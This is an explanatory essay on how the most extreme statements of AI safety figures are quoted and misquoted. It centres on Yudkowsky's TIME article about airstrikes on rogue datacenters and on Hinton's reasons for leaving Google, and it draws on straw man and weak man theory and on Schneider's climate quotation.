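# Quoting the most extreme statements of AI safety figures

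## The people quoted, and the ways a quotation can mislead

AI safety is research and advocacy that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, including the loss of human control over it. Part of the field worries about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every intellectual task. A smaller part thinks such a system would probably kill everyone, a possibility usually called extinction risk.

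Most people who have heard of this smaller group know it through a few lines: a sentence in TIME magazine about destroying a rogue datacenter by airstrike, some very high personal estimates of the chance of disaster, and a book title containing the words "everyone dies". Opponents repeat these lines as evidence that the field is reckless or unhinged, and often call the speakers "doomers". The speakers and their friends reply that the lines are quoted without the context that gave them their meaning, which is true of some lines but not others.

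### The people

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and self-taught researcher, co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He wrote the airstrike sentence, and he has argued for two decades that a superintelligence would by default pursue goals incompatible with human survival. Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, is MIRI's president. He and Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Both want governments to agree internationally to stop the development of superintelligence.

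At OpenAI, Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and in 2024 the US government hired him to lead safety work at its new AI Safety Institute. He has argued with Yudkowsky in public for years, largely about how suddenly AI would overtake people. He is much more hopeful than Yudkowsky, but his estimates of the chance of disaster are still high enough to make headlines.

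Geoffrey Hinton has the largest scientific reputation of the four. His work on neural networks, which underlie today's chatbots, earned him a share of the 2018 Turing Award and later a Nobel Prize in Physics. In a 2021 speech he still called robots taking over "a very long way off", according to CNN's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology’s dangers*. By May 2023 he was telling a conference that AI posed a fairly imminent "existential threat", as MIT Sloan reported. But he does not support MIRI's programme. He said in an interview for *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, a 2025 episode of the One Decision podcast, that he saw no chance of stopping AI development and hoped people could learn to build a superintelligence that does not want to get rid of them.

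### How a quotation goes wrong

All quotation is out of context in some sense, as Fallacy Files' *Quoting Out of Context* points out, but this is a fault only when the missing context changes the meaning. The shorter the passage, the more its meaning depends on the surrounding text, which matters for people whose views on AI reach the public in quotations of a dozen words.

Walton and Macagno (2009), in *Wrenching from Context*, use the idea of commitment to explain when a quotation changes a speaker's meaning. Anyone who makes a statement commits to a claim that others may fairly ask them to defend. A bad quotation leaves the speaker answerable for a claim they did not make, or for a stronger one than they made. Walton and Macagno also use the idea to distinguish between misquotation, the neglect of qualifications and the straw man, which is the refutation of a distorted version of someone's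 view.

Suppose an engineer writes to a town council: "If the town does not replace the cables, the bridge will probably fall within ten years. I have not inspected the north tower." The local paper can mislead its readers about her in several ways.

- A fabricated quotation attributes to her words she did not write. The paper prints "Every bridge in this county is a death trap" between quotation marks.
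- A dropped condition turns her warning into a flat prediction. "The bridge will probably fall within ten years" is her wording to the letter, but the "if" has gone, and with it the town's power to prevent the collapse.
- A cut-off qualification leaves her claim standing and removes its limits. The paper quotes her opening sentence whole and omits the north tower, so she looks more thorough than she was.
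- A changed paraphrase does its work outside the quotation marks. "Engineer demands closure of bridge", runs the headline, when she asked for new cables.
- An accurate line from an unrepresentative speaker misleads about everyone else. The paper prints both her sentences under "Engineers expect bridge to fall", although nineteen of her twenty colleagues think the cables are sound.

An accurate and representative quotation is fair, even when it alarms readers and embarrasses the speaker. If the paper prints both sentences and most of the engineers agree with her, it has misled nobody, however much it frightens the town.

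Dropping a condition is, strictly, one way of neglecting a qualification. It deserves its own name because the "if" determines what she is claiming, whereas the remark about the tower affects how much weight to give the claim. A paraphrase is no safer than a quotation. *Interpreting Straw Man Argumentation* (2017), a book by Macagno and Walton, lists misreporting with misquoting and wrenching from context as ways of modifying an opponent's position to make it easier to attack.

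Quote-mining means searching a person's words for lines that help a case against them and presenting those lines without their qualifications. Using the term accuses the quoter of intent, which is usually hard to prove. An editor who trims a sentence to fit a column can do the same damage as someone who misleads on purpose, and researchers have run experiments on how such cuts affect readers' opinions of the speaker. A critic can show that a quotation changed the meaning without guessing at the motive. Macagno and Walton argue in a later paper on manipulated quotation that the critic can check what the speaker originally asserted and correct the record from that.

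### Schneider's "scary scenarios"

Climate science had this dispute over quotation decades before AI safety did. In October 1989, *Discover* printed an interview with Stephen Schneider, a climatologist later at Stanford, and people have quoted one passage from it ever since.

In the passage, as he reprinted it in 1996, Schneider described two conflicting duties. Scientists must tell the whole truth, with "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". They are also human beings who want a better world, which here means a lower risk of disastrous climate change, and for that they need public support, which requires media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements", Schneider continued, and say little about any doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve, and said each scientist had to decide on the right balance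 "between being effective and being honest". He ended with "I hope that means being both."

Shortened versions of the Schneider quotation spread widely. *Sensoid wars* (2010), an essay that recommends a strategic use of the media, reproduces only the lines from public support to the scary scenarios and the doubts. It presents them as a "remarkably candid" account of how people concerned with global warming operate. ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009) traces another version, which the blogger had seen in a YouTube comment and assumed was made up. A search found thousands of copies, all on blogs or in newspaper editorials. This version keeps the sentence about effectiveness and honesty but omits both the double ethical bind and the closing hope, with no ellipsis where the bind was. It may be the worse cut of the two, because without the hope, the remark about balance becomes the conclusion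 and reads like permission to trade some honesty for some effect.

In March 1996, Schneider was quoted as saying something he had never said. Julian Simon, an economist who held that nearly every measure of human welfare was improving, wrote an article for *APS News*, the newspaper of the American Physical Society, in which he attributed to Schneider the sentence "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Simon told the editor after the issue had gone to press that the quotation was wrong, but by Schneider's account the corrected version he offered was still only part of the passage. Schneider added that he had explained the context to Simon during a television debate in November 1995. If so, carelessness is a poor explanation, though we have only Schneider's word that he did.

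Stephen Schneider wrote in his reply that he had been expressing disdain for a soundbite culture that gives nobody time for both the caveats and the threats. He recommended choosing metaphors that convey urgency and uncertainty together, and backing short statements with articles and books that give the details. He was writing seven years after the interview, with his reputation at stake, so his account deserves some skepticism. But he could cite his book *Global Warming* for the advice on metaphors, and its 1990 edition came out soon after the interview, so that advice is hard to dismiss as an excuse he thought of later.

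Even so, the full text does not settle everything in Schneider's favour. By "we have to", he could have been describing a pressure or accepting it, and hoping to be both effective and honest is a weaker commitment than promising never to exaggerate. A critic who quoted all of it could still ask what he thought a scientist should do when effectiveness and honesty conflict. Readers need the whole passage to weigh that question. Curry (2011), a climatologist and blogger who has often criticised the mainstream of her field, quoted the whole passage, including its last sentence, and directed readers to Schneider's later writing on science and the media.

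### Hinton's reasons for leaving Google

A milder example of a paraphrase that changes the speaker's meaning comes from AI. On 1 May 2023 *The New York Times* published an article by Cade Metz on Hinton's departure from Google. Metz wrote that Hinton had quit so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, and that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had left. Hinton objected on Twitter the same day, writing that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google" and that the company had "acted very responsibly". DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported this as a denial that he had left to criticise his former employer.

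In a further tweet, which B&T's *If I Hadn’t Done It, Somebody Else Would Have* reprints, Hinton complained that the article "could easily be interpreted as implying" that he left Google to criticize it. He did not accuse anyone of inventing words. Walton and Macagno's concept of implicature, what a statement suggests without asserting it, applies here too. The article reported two true things close together, that Hinton wanted to speak freely and that he had held back criticism of Google while employed there. From these, a reader can infer that he left over a grievance against the company rather than out of worry about the technology. The difference is small enough that a fair-minded editor could have missed it.

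In July 2025 a host of the One Decision podcast introduced Hinton as someone who had left Google partly to speak more freely. He told her that the tale of the honest scientist who had to leave to tell the truth was "a great story and it's a myth". He said he had retired because he was 75 and could no longer program well, and that his wish to talk about risks at a particular meeting had affected only when he left. Sun (2025) reported similar remarks that September, including that he still had a lot to watch on Netflix, and presented them as Hinton dispelling media claims. But that claim is close to Hinton's own tweet of May 2023.

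The two accounts may be compatible. Hinton also told the podcast that his boss had invited him to stay, do safety research and say what he liked, and that he had refused because people who take a company's money end up censoring themselves. By this account, speaking freely was one of his reasons for leaving, though not the main one. A speaker knows best what he meant, but his memory and emphasis can change, so what he said at the time should count alongside what he says later.

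### The weak man

Checking a quotation against the original exposes an invented sentence or a missing "if". It doesn't help when the quotation is accurate but the speaker is unrepresentative. Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, identified this tactic as a new form of the straw man fallacy and considered what its prevalence means for political debate. It is usually called the weak man.

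When one side of a dispute has both good and poor arguments, a critic can pick a poor one, report it faithfully, refute it, and then treat the whole side as beaten. This is called a weak man argument, and only the last step is at fault. Skeptic Ink's *The Use and Misuse of Straw Men in Argumentation* (2014), summarising Aikin and Casey's *Straw Men, Weak Men, and Hollow Men* (2011), explains that the error can occur even when the critic reads the argument exactly as its maker intended, because it wrongs the opposition in general, not the person quoted. The Non Sequitur's *The weak man* describes the fault as passing off the defeat of a weak argument as the defeat of a strong one. Aikin and Casey also describe the hollow man, in which the critic attacks a view that no actual opponent has put forward.

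Aikin and Casey also hold that each of these has cases that are not fallacious, so not every unwelcome quotation deserves the charge of "weak man". A critic who refutes Yudkowsky and claims only to have refuted Yudkowsky has not substituted a weaker opponent for a stronger one. A poor argument may also be the one that persuades voters or legislators, and then somebody ought to answer it, even if there are better arguments in the journals.

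Calling a quotation a weak man also takes more than showing that it is extreme. The argument behind it has to be weak, and careful reasoning can lead to an extreme conclusion. So a defender of AI safety who objects that critics keep quoting Yudkowsky has to show that others in the field reason better than he does, as well as differently. Yudkowsky's supporters would agree that others reason differently but dispute that they reason better.

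Defenders can err in the opposite direction. Aikin and Casey (2016), in *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*, use "iron man" to mean an inappropriate rebuilding of someone's argument into a stronger one than they offered. A friend who explains that a reckless sentence was really a measured policy proposal may be doing this. The remedy is the same as for a quotation cut by a hostile critic, which is to check what the speaker committed to in the original words, including any conditions.

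## Four views of quoting the extreme statements

People who agree on what a speaker said can still disagree about whether opponents should keep quoting it. Many critics of AI safety think the famous lines are fair evidence about the field. The speakers and their allies tend to answer that critics distort the lines to avoid addressing the argument. Many people in the field think the quotations are accurate enough, and that the speakers should have foreseen how opponents would use them. Others hold that the extreme claim is the message, so anyone who believes it should keep repeating it and explaining why.

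### The lines are fair evidence

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who wrote *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication*, has collected alarming statements about AI since the spring of 2023. Her early Techdirt piece, *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, examined the public remarks of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology; and Yudkowsky. It also defined "doomer" by seven criteria. Six were her own, including making up scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, having no evidence for them, and asking frightened people for support. The seventh, blindness to trade-offs, came from another critic, Adam Thierer. By her count, Harris and Yudkowsky met all seven, while the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had asked online whether his fear of misinformation made him a doomer, did not meet them all.

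The project has grown since. The newsletter issues that Weiss-Blatt lists on her blog discuss media coverage of AI, the metaphors that shape regulation, and the half a billion dollars that effective altruists put into work on existential risk. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and AI safety is one of its main causes. She also keeps recordings. When a podcast host deleted his interview with Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, whose colleagues feared he might turn violent, she had already downloaded it.

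Weiss-Blatt (2026), reviewing a documentary in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, argued that viewers deserve to know the "full scope of the more extreme positions" that interviewees such as Yudkowsky and Connor Leahy have taken elsewhere. Leahy, of the company Conjecture, has called for a 20-year pause in AI development. For a similar purpose, her review of 2024 paired alarming statements with what the speakers did afterwards, using the refrain "Next thing you know". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute spoke of "the kind of cancer that kills all of humanity" and went on to address a forum of the US Congress. Leahy said he did not expect humanity to survive the century, and later spoke to the House of Lords about extinction.

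This is a good argument for quoting Leahy and Yudkowsky. They published their proposals on purpose, and they want governments to adopt them. People generally consider it fair to bring up a lobbyist's old speeches when he testifies. Yudkowsky has not withdrawn the airstrike sentence and was still defending it in 2026.

A record of old statements also lets people judge them in light of what happened later. Weiss-Blatt's example is a proposal by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, to ban open-source models trained with more than 10^23 calculations. Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023, was already above the limit, and she thinks such proposals look even more ridiculous now. The example counts against the people who picked the number, but it has much less bearing on warnings about superintelligence, which nobody has built yet.

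Critics also quote the lines to show where the premises lead. Haldar, in *AI doomers will doom us*, thinks podcast hosts should have stopped Yudkowsky when he got to airstrikes, because he was willing to risk a real nuclear war to prevent a theoretical catastrophe. This has force as an argument about policy but is weaker as an argument about AI. If a physicist calculated that a reactor was about to explode, the disruption of evacuating the city would not show that her calculation was wrong, but it would be an excellent reason to check it and to ask how often she had been right before.

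In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay first published on the website of the company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) give another reason for quoting one man so often. They wanted to reply to critics who had told them that their work would destroy the world. They found no standard argument or text that united the AI safety community, but it did have "a central figure" in Yudkowsky. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of attacking a weak man, because if a movement has no agreed case, its best-known advocate is an obvious person to answer.

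Weiss-Blatt does not always quote as carefully as her argument requires. In the *Playbook* she noted that Altman had said "lights out for all of us" while describing the bad case. But when she announced the article on her blog, she turned the phrase into a nickname for him and left out that he was describing the bad case. In her 2026 film review she quoted the airstrike sentence correctly and named governments as the ones who would act. But she ended the review by complaining about filmmakers who give a platform to advocates of "bombing data centers", and she put that phrase in quotation marks although Yudkowsky says he never used those words.

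### Critics distort the lines to avoid the argument

Yudkowsky made his fullest complaint in April 2026, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's house (Nolan, 2026). *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) begins with the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's line that anyone who keeps refusing to pay taxes will eventually face a gun. All law rests on force in this sense, yet most people do not hear a call for a new tax as a call for violence, because they know the rule in advance and can stay safe by obeying it. Yudkowsky wants a ban on superintelligence to work the same way, with force that is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

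He also argues that critics miss the distinction because they oppose AI regulation and would like the danger of extinction to imply something monstrous, which would let them dismiss the danger without finding out whether it is real. He calls this an appeal to consequences, and ridicules the idea that a proposition must be false if somebody might use it to justify violence. He accuses some accelerationists, people who want AI to advance faster, of lying about his proposal, though he says that not all of them do.

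Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and puts the chance of AI ending the human future by 2050 at about 50 percent, compares a policy to a tree of possibilities. In most branches of a proposal for an enforced treaty, everyone keeps the treaty and nobody gets hurt, but any such proposal also has a branch in which somebody breaks it and the signatories use force. Shapira admits that an airstrike is violence. But in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, the recording of an April 2026 debate, he argued that calling the whole tree a call for violence because of that one branch is "actively misleading".

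His guest, the independent AI engineer John Alioto, objected when Shapira described a treaty that nations voted for democratically. Alioto told him "you're restating his position incorrectly", since Yudkowsky's article had made no exception for allies or for countries that never signed. Alioto was describing something close to Aikin and Casey's iron man, in which a friend replaces the speaker's position with an improved version. He also accused Shapira of a double standard, saying that Shapira could trace every step from today's chatbots to the end of the world but could not see how talk of airstrikes might affect the people who heard it.

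Yudkowsky and Shapira make slightly different complaints. Yudkowsky says the airstrike sentence is clear even out of context if people quote it accurately, so he objects to altered wording. Shapira also objects to what critics write around an accurate quotation. He discussed the mischaracterisation of the line again in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, another interview from 2026. Both men want people to read the original. Yudkowsky asked for the full TIME article to be copied to MIRI's blog because TIME charges readers in some countries. The version on LessWrong, a forum he founded, includes clarifying notes that he wrote on Twitter.

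Their evidence for distortion is better than their evidence about motive. One reader in Yudkowsky's own community wrote that he had begun to worry about Yudkowsky's judgement when the TIME article called for nuclear strikes on AI centres. When others told him that the article contained no such call, he reread it, agreed that he had misremembered, and withdrew the claim, though he still thought Yudkowsky came dangerously close to hoping for war. He had been debating within the community for some time, so he had no need to misquote Yudkowsky to avoid an argument. He had read about airstrikes and, elsewhere in the article, about accepting some risk of a nuclear exchange, and had combined the two in memory.

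### The authors should have foreseen the damage

The same reader made a second criticism, which he did not withdraw. He thought Yudkowsky was terrible at public relations and could not talk about AI risk without polarising people, at a time when the subject had mostly stayed out of party politics. He also thought Yudkowsky had made misleadingly confident statements in TIME, and that ordinary readers would have no way of noticing this.

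Effective altruists raised similar objections in an online discussion as soon as the article came out in March 2023. One commenter, less convinced of doom than Yudkowsky, expected the demand for a shutdown to fail and damage the field's credibility, making it harder to work with people who took the safety problem seriously but also wanted to use AI to improve the world. Another was uneasy about the wording because hostile reactions were so predictable, but he wondered whether they might be worth accepting to get the idea into public debate.

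Some of the objections were about the content. One participant said it was time to take seriously the movement's own warnings against doing "crazy-sounding stuff" whenever a quick expected-value calculation seems to favour it. Almost any harm looks small when everyone's life is at stake, and he feared that such reasoning had led to a proposal for preemptive strikes. Another praised Yudkowsky's honesty and granted that the plan made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99 percent. He called it "absolutely insane" for people who, like him, put the chance below 20 percent, though he said he was frightened of advanced AI too.

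These critics disagree more than the label "insider criticism" suggests. An editor could have fixed careless wording of a sound plan, but better wording would only have hidden the fault in a wrong one. Shapira and Alioto spent part of their debate on whether Yudkowsky should have written of a "strong deterrent" instead of airstrikes. Alioto was sure the wording did harm. He said violent rhetoric silences the speaker's own voice, and he told Shapira to be like Carl Sagan, the astronomer who campaigned against nuclear weapons with arguments.

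One effective altruist sent the article to four friends unconnected to AI or the movement to see how it read to outsiders. One friend could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but thought that if experts took the possibility seriously, it made sense to slow down drastically. Another found it natural that something powerful, poorly understood and fast-moving would be dangerous, but thought the article was overwrought and its argument was missing steps. Four friends are too small a sample to prove much, but most people in the discussion were guessing about readers unlike themselves without asking any.

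Criticism of the wording continued in 2026, even from people who agreed with nearly all of the argument. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky compared violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, trying to show that it would not stop AI. One reader, who said he had wanted to write the same essay, commented that the comparison would not persuade anyone tempted to attack Altman. Such a person would see Altman as one of the causes of the race to build AI, and no one thinks that puppies cause cancer. He suggested comparing the attacker to a man who bombs nuclear power plants to end cancer.

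Yudkowsky answers the charge of carelessness by arguing that if he had left out enforcement, the same critics would have called him naive for thinking that a treaty enforces itself. That may be true of his opponents, but it doesn't address the concern of the effective altruists in the 2023 discussion, who were worried about losing friendly readers. One of his defenders there gave them a better reply, arguing that the proposal treats AI much as governments already treat the spread of nuclear weapons and that only Yudkowsky's frankness was unusual.

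### The extreme claim is the message

MIRI uses frankness as a strategy. According to the review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, MIRI's leaders think the public is tired of focus-group-approved language and might turn against AI if someone made the case clearly and without hedging. The book's title follows this strategy. The chapters support it with a basic case that AI is dangerous and a story of how disaster might happen, which the book presents as only an example, and then discuss what to do.

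The first argument for speaking this way is that it is honest. Someone who expects everyone to die but talks in public about "challenges" is misleading the audience. A participant in the 2023 discussion among effective altruists defended the TIME article on these grounds, saying that nobody could expect a man so sure of doom to suggest only better safety research. Stephen Schneider thought scientists had to balance being effective against being honest, but for someone who sincerely believes extinction is coming, the dramatic statement is also the honest one. Schneider also thought scientists had a duty to admit their doubts, and that duty still applies because a sincere person can be far too certain.

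Another commenter in that discussion made the related objection that people who know their estimate is far above that of most experts should be slow to take extreme action on it, even after adjusting it for the disagreement. He granted that recommending such action to governments is less dangerous than taking it, because governments also listen to other experts.

Another argument for extreme statements is the size of the request. In TIME, Yudkowsky argued that politicians would accept a worldwide halt only if they realised that their own children would die otherwise. He is blunt about force in particular because, he says, wars have started when one country failed to understand what another would do, so a state that might break the ban needs to be told the consequences plainly beforehand. Shapira defends the use of emotion even more bluntly. "Fearmongering gets a bad rap", he told the podcast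 The Bayesian Conspiracy, according to his own transcript, adding that somebody has to "deliver some fear".

Most people who hold this view know that a few listeners may react badly. Yudkowsky accepts that a movement's leaders have a duty to tell their followers to behave, and says they do. But he does not think speech on important matters should be "held hostage to the whim of any madman", least of all when the subject is a danger to everyone.

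There is little evidence that the strategy works. *Today might be my last birthday*, a post by an advocate who has come to believe that governments can listen, credits several things with making it easier to get people's attention, including a one-sentence statement on extinction risk signed by hundreds of scientists, important people's endorsements of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Hinton's Nobel Prize. Some of that supports MIRI. But every item involves respected people, and the advocate does not say that the book's title alone would have gotten anyone's attention.

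The claim has also spread beyond MIRI. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, drew a large audience with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and several of the company's safety researchers backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, put the odds of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Fortune (2026). That is still far from saying "everyone dies", but his decision to publish the figure fits the view that people who believe the risk is this high should say so.

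### Holding more than one view

Yudkowsky and Shapira think critics distort the extreme statements, but also that people should repeat them. These views are consistent because they want people to quote the claims with their conditions and reasons. An author and a critic can also both be at fault over the same sentence, when the author words a warning badly and the critic then quotes it without its condition.

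Weiss-Blatt and MIRI partly agree about quoting Yudkowsky's extreme statements. She accuses the documentary of "sane-washing" him, and he says he deliberately avoided the obscuring language of politics. Both would be happy for every viewer to learn that he wrote about airstrikes, though she expects viewers to be appalled by him and he hopes they will be frightened of superintelligence.

It is harder to hold both that an author should have softened a sentence and that he should keep repeating it. But a person can judge the statements separately, and defend the book's title while regretting the statement about airstrikes. Weiss-Blatt's claim to be quoting fairly and Yudkowsky's claim of distortion conflict only when they are about the same quotation. Sharing a sentence that really appeared in a magazine is different from sharing one invented in a tweet, even if the critics who share them have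 the same purpose.

Four disagreements remain, and each view depends on at least one of them.

- Did the quotations change the meaning? Yudkowsky's complaint stands or falls on this, and comparing the texts can settle a good part of it.
- Do the speakers represent the field? Barnett and colleagues can point to Yudkowsky's influence, and the effective altruists who called his plan insane are evidence on the other side.
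- Do the statements lead to violence? Weiss-Blatt blamed "AI existential risk" rhetoric for the radicalisation of the man accused of attacking Altman's home, NonZero Newsletter reported, while Yudkowsky says that anyone who understands the danger can see that attacks are useless. Tech Policy Press published a call for less apocalyptic language as a way to reduce the risk.
- Did the quoting shape the field's public image? People who call the lines a liability assume that it did harm, and MIRI is betting that a blunt claim wins more people than it drives away.

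## The airstrike sentence in TIME

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's new model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign it. He wrote in TIME on 29 March that the letter asked for too little, because the most likely result of building a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Towards the end of the article he listed what governments would have to do instead. Critics have quoted two sentences from that list ever since, often inaccurately.

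### What he proposed

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. Governments would shut down the large clusters of specialised chips (GPUs) where companies do this training. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for it, and lower the cap over the years as training methods became more efficient. Governments and militaries would get no exemption. He wrote that he might exempt AIs that work only on problems in biology, but would drop that exception if it complicated things.

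Countries would immediately sign multinational agreements to stop the banned work from moving abroad, and would track every GPU sold. Force comes up only after this, and only for the case where "intelligence says that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster". Countries would then need to be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach of the moratorium, and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

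The "if" therefore applies to the airstrike too. Yudkowsky was asking for a willingness to strike if a moratorium was already in place and intelligence services found a country building a cluster in spite of it.

He never says who would strike, though, because his verbs are imperatives with no subject. The nearest candidates are the "allied nuclear countries" of the next paragraph. He also does not say who would decide, or whether the offender would first get a warning and a chance to stop. The only offender he mentions is a country that never joined the agreement, and he does not discuss members that cheat. To call that country's datacenter "rogue", he has to assume that the moratorium binds every state, including those that refused it.

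In one sentence of the next paragraph, Yudkowsky wanted diplomats to make it explicit that preventing extinction by AI was "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that the allied countries were "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs. He did not ask anyone to fire a nuclear weapon. But both sides fire in an exchange, and he did not say which he expected to fire first.

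### From "airstrike" to "bombing"

Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication for the industry he wanted to restrict, ran an accurate headline. It quoted the airstrike clause word for word and added that he was calling for a ban on large GPU clusters.

Futurism, a technology news site, paraphrased instead. Its headline, preserved in a Lifeboat Foundation repost, was "Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers to Stop Rise of AI". This changes "be willing to" to "calls for", and a rogue datacenter to datacenters in general. It also changes the purpose. In Yudkowsky's plan, the moratorium stops AI and the airstrike protects the moratorium, but the headline implies that the bombing itself would stop AI. In the terms of the bridge example, this is a changed paraphrase that also drops a condition. It is not a fabricated quotation, because it has no quotation marks.

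Under the headline, the site printed the airstrike clause correctly, including the "if", but wrote in its own words that he wanted to end AI "militantly" and "by any means necessary". Its long quotation of his measures stops just before the sentence about multinational agreements, so readers later see "the agreement" without knowing what it is. The site's mention of "future anti-AI sanctions" at least shows readers that the rules do not exist yet. The site also ended one quotation at his semicolon and began the airstrike clause as a new sentence, a common practice among reporters that here separates the strike from its condition.

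Other writers dropped more. AI Magazine's *Rogue data centres may need to be destroyed* begins, "We may have to bomb rogue data centres to save humanity." This keeps "rogue" and the uncertainty of "may" but leaves out the treaty. Gianluca Riccio went furthest, in an Italian article on the blog of Beppe Grillo, the comedian who co-founded the Five Star Movement. He began by saying that an expert believed bombing datacenters was the only way to stop AI, and called this a shock proposal. His opening leaves out the moratorium and presents the last resort as the proposal itself.

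Weiss-Blatt's *Playbook*, published in Techdirt in mid-April 2023, quotes the airstrike clause exactly but gives it in place of the article's title, which was "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down". She then described the public debate as moving from a six-month pause to "wait, it's not enough, so data centers should be bombed". She used quotation marks here to imitate a mood and did not attribute the words to Yudkowsky. Anyone who had just read the previous paragraph could tell the imitation from the quotation. The quotation marks around "bombing data centers" in her later film review come much closer to a fabricated quotation.

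Investors also took up the line. Mike Solana, who worked at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, wrote a Pirate Wires article with the mocking headline *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*. He quoted both sentences from TIME accurately, then repeated "ROGUE DATACENTER" in capitals. He also said that among opponents of abortion he had only ever believed the ones who planted pipe bombs at clinics. This turned a proposal about air forces into a test of what private believers should do, a particularly damaging change because it alters who does the bombing.

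Shapira recalls that Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, tweeted in 2023 that Yudkowsky was calling for violence. If so, Andreessen was interpreting the article, and whether his interpretation was fair depends on what "violence" means. Whoever made the charge first, Yudkowsky was already answering it on 30 March.

### From "some risk" to nuclear strikes

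The nuclear sentence was reported less accurately. VICE's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, is defensible. Someone who puts preventing extinction by AI above preventing a nuclear exchange does think nuclear war is the lesser evil, at least if "advanced AI" means the kind that kills everyone. But the article claims Yudkowsky said the world must "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology". This presents him as willing to start a nuclear war, although the only attack he proposed was an airstrike. VICE quoted both of his sentences correctly further down, so a careful reader could have caught the mistake.

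VICE also made an objection that did not depend on changing the wording. The United States and China are the countries racing to build AI, so the most likely airstrike would be one of them hitting the other. The Pentagon had just shot down a Chinese balloon and would be unlikely to respond mildly to an attack on a datacenter in San Antonio.

In Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt quoted the ranking of the two disasters but left out the following words about running "some risk". She then wrote that he was "explicitly advocating violent solutions to AI". The omitted words qualify the ranking, which on its own sets no limit on what a government might do. They at least describe what he was asking governments to accept.

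Yudkowsky replied on 31 March, and the copy of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum has the reply at the end. He wrote that allied countries should be prepared to destroy a datacenter that might kill everyone on Earth, even if its nuclear-armed owner threatened to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The nuclear risk he meant was this retaliation. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first, and saw no reason to give it up in order to add "first use of GPU farms" to the list of forbidden things.

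He imagined that Britain, the United States and China came to believe that large training runs might wipe out their own populations, and that Russia began building a large GPU farm. He argued that they would not let Russia finish it, even if they knew Russia would retaliate, so it would be vital for Russia to know this beforehand. The example also partly answers VICE, since it puts the two main rivals on the same side, but only by assuming that the most difficult diplomacy has already succeeded.

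He also claimed that the intended meaning was obvious to anyone who had not first heard a false account of the article. That is doubtful. A LessWrong member who shared the reply there disagreed with this part, because some members who liked Yudkowsky's work seemed to have read the article quickly, on their own, and come away thinking of nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky himself said that nobody should be vague about this subject, but "exchange" was vague about who would start it.

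Another critic, an effective altruist, found the nuclear sentence vague but concluded from the article that it only made sense as a threat to bomb datacenters in nuclear-armed countries. He offered to correct his post if Yudkowsky had meant something else. He thought the threat was a terrible idea. He imagined Xi Jinping giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI or face airstrikes on Silicon Valley, and put the chance that the Americans would comply at under 1 percent, because giving in would invite more threats. He thought they would probably speed up their AI research and hide the datacenters, and China would then have to back down or start a war. He argued that a treaty with many signatories would face the same problem as soon as one nuclear power refused to join.

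Some readers thought it hardly mattered who fired first. One accepted that Yudkowsky had not proposed a nuclear first strike, but asked why anyone should care about the difference when his proposal would provoke a second strike. The difference matters because a nuclear first strike makes nuclear war certain, while an airstrike only risks it. Any government that promises to defend an ally against a nuclear power accepts some risk of nuclear war. The reader's question is still a good one, because much depends on how large the risk is.

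### "How many people are allowed to die"

The day after Yudkowsky explained the nuclear sentence, someone said that he had gestured at nuclear risk and asked him how many people were allowed to die to prevent AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks). Truthdig's *‘Before It's Too Late, Buddy’* dates the exchange to three days after the TIME article, which makes it 1 April 2023.

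Yudkowsky wrote, without giving a number, that enough people should survive close enough together to form a viable breeding population "with room to spare", and that they should have a sustainable food supply. He added that as long as this was true, there was "still a chance of reaching the stars someday".

He later deleted the post because he worried that some people would take its wording as advocating a nuclear first strike, but he did not say he had changed his mind about the limit. The post also doesn't contradict what he had written the day before about who would use nuclear weapons, because it was about how much loss he would accept to avoid extinction.

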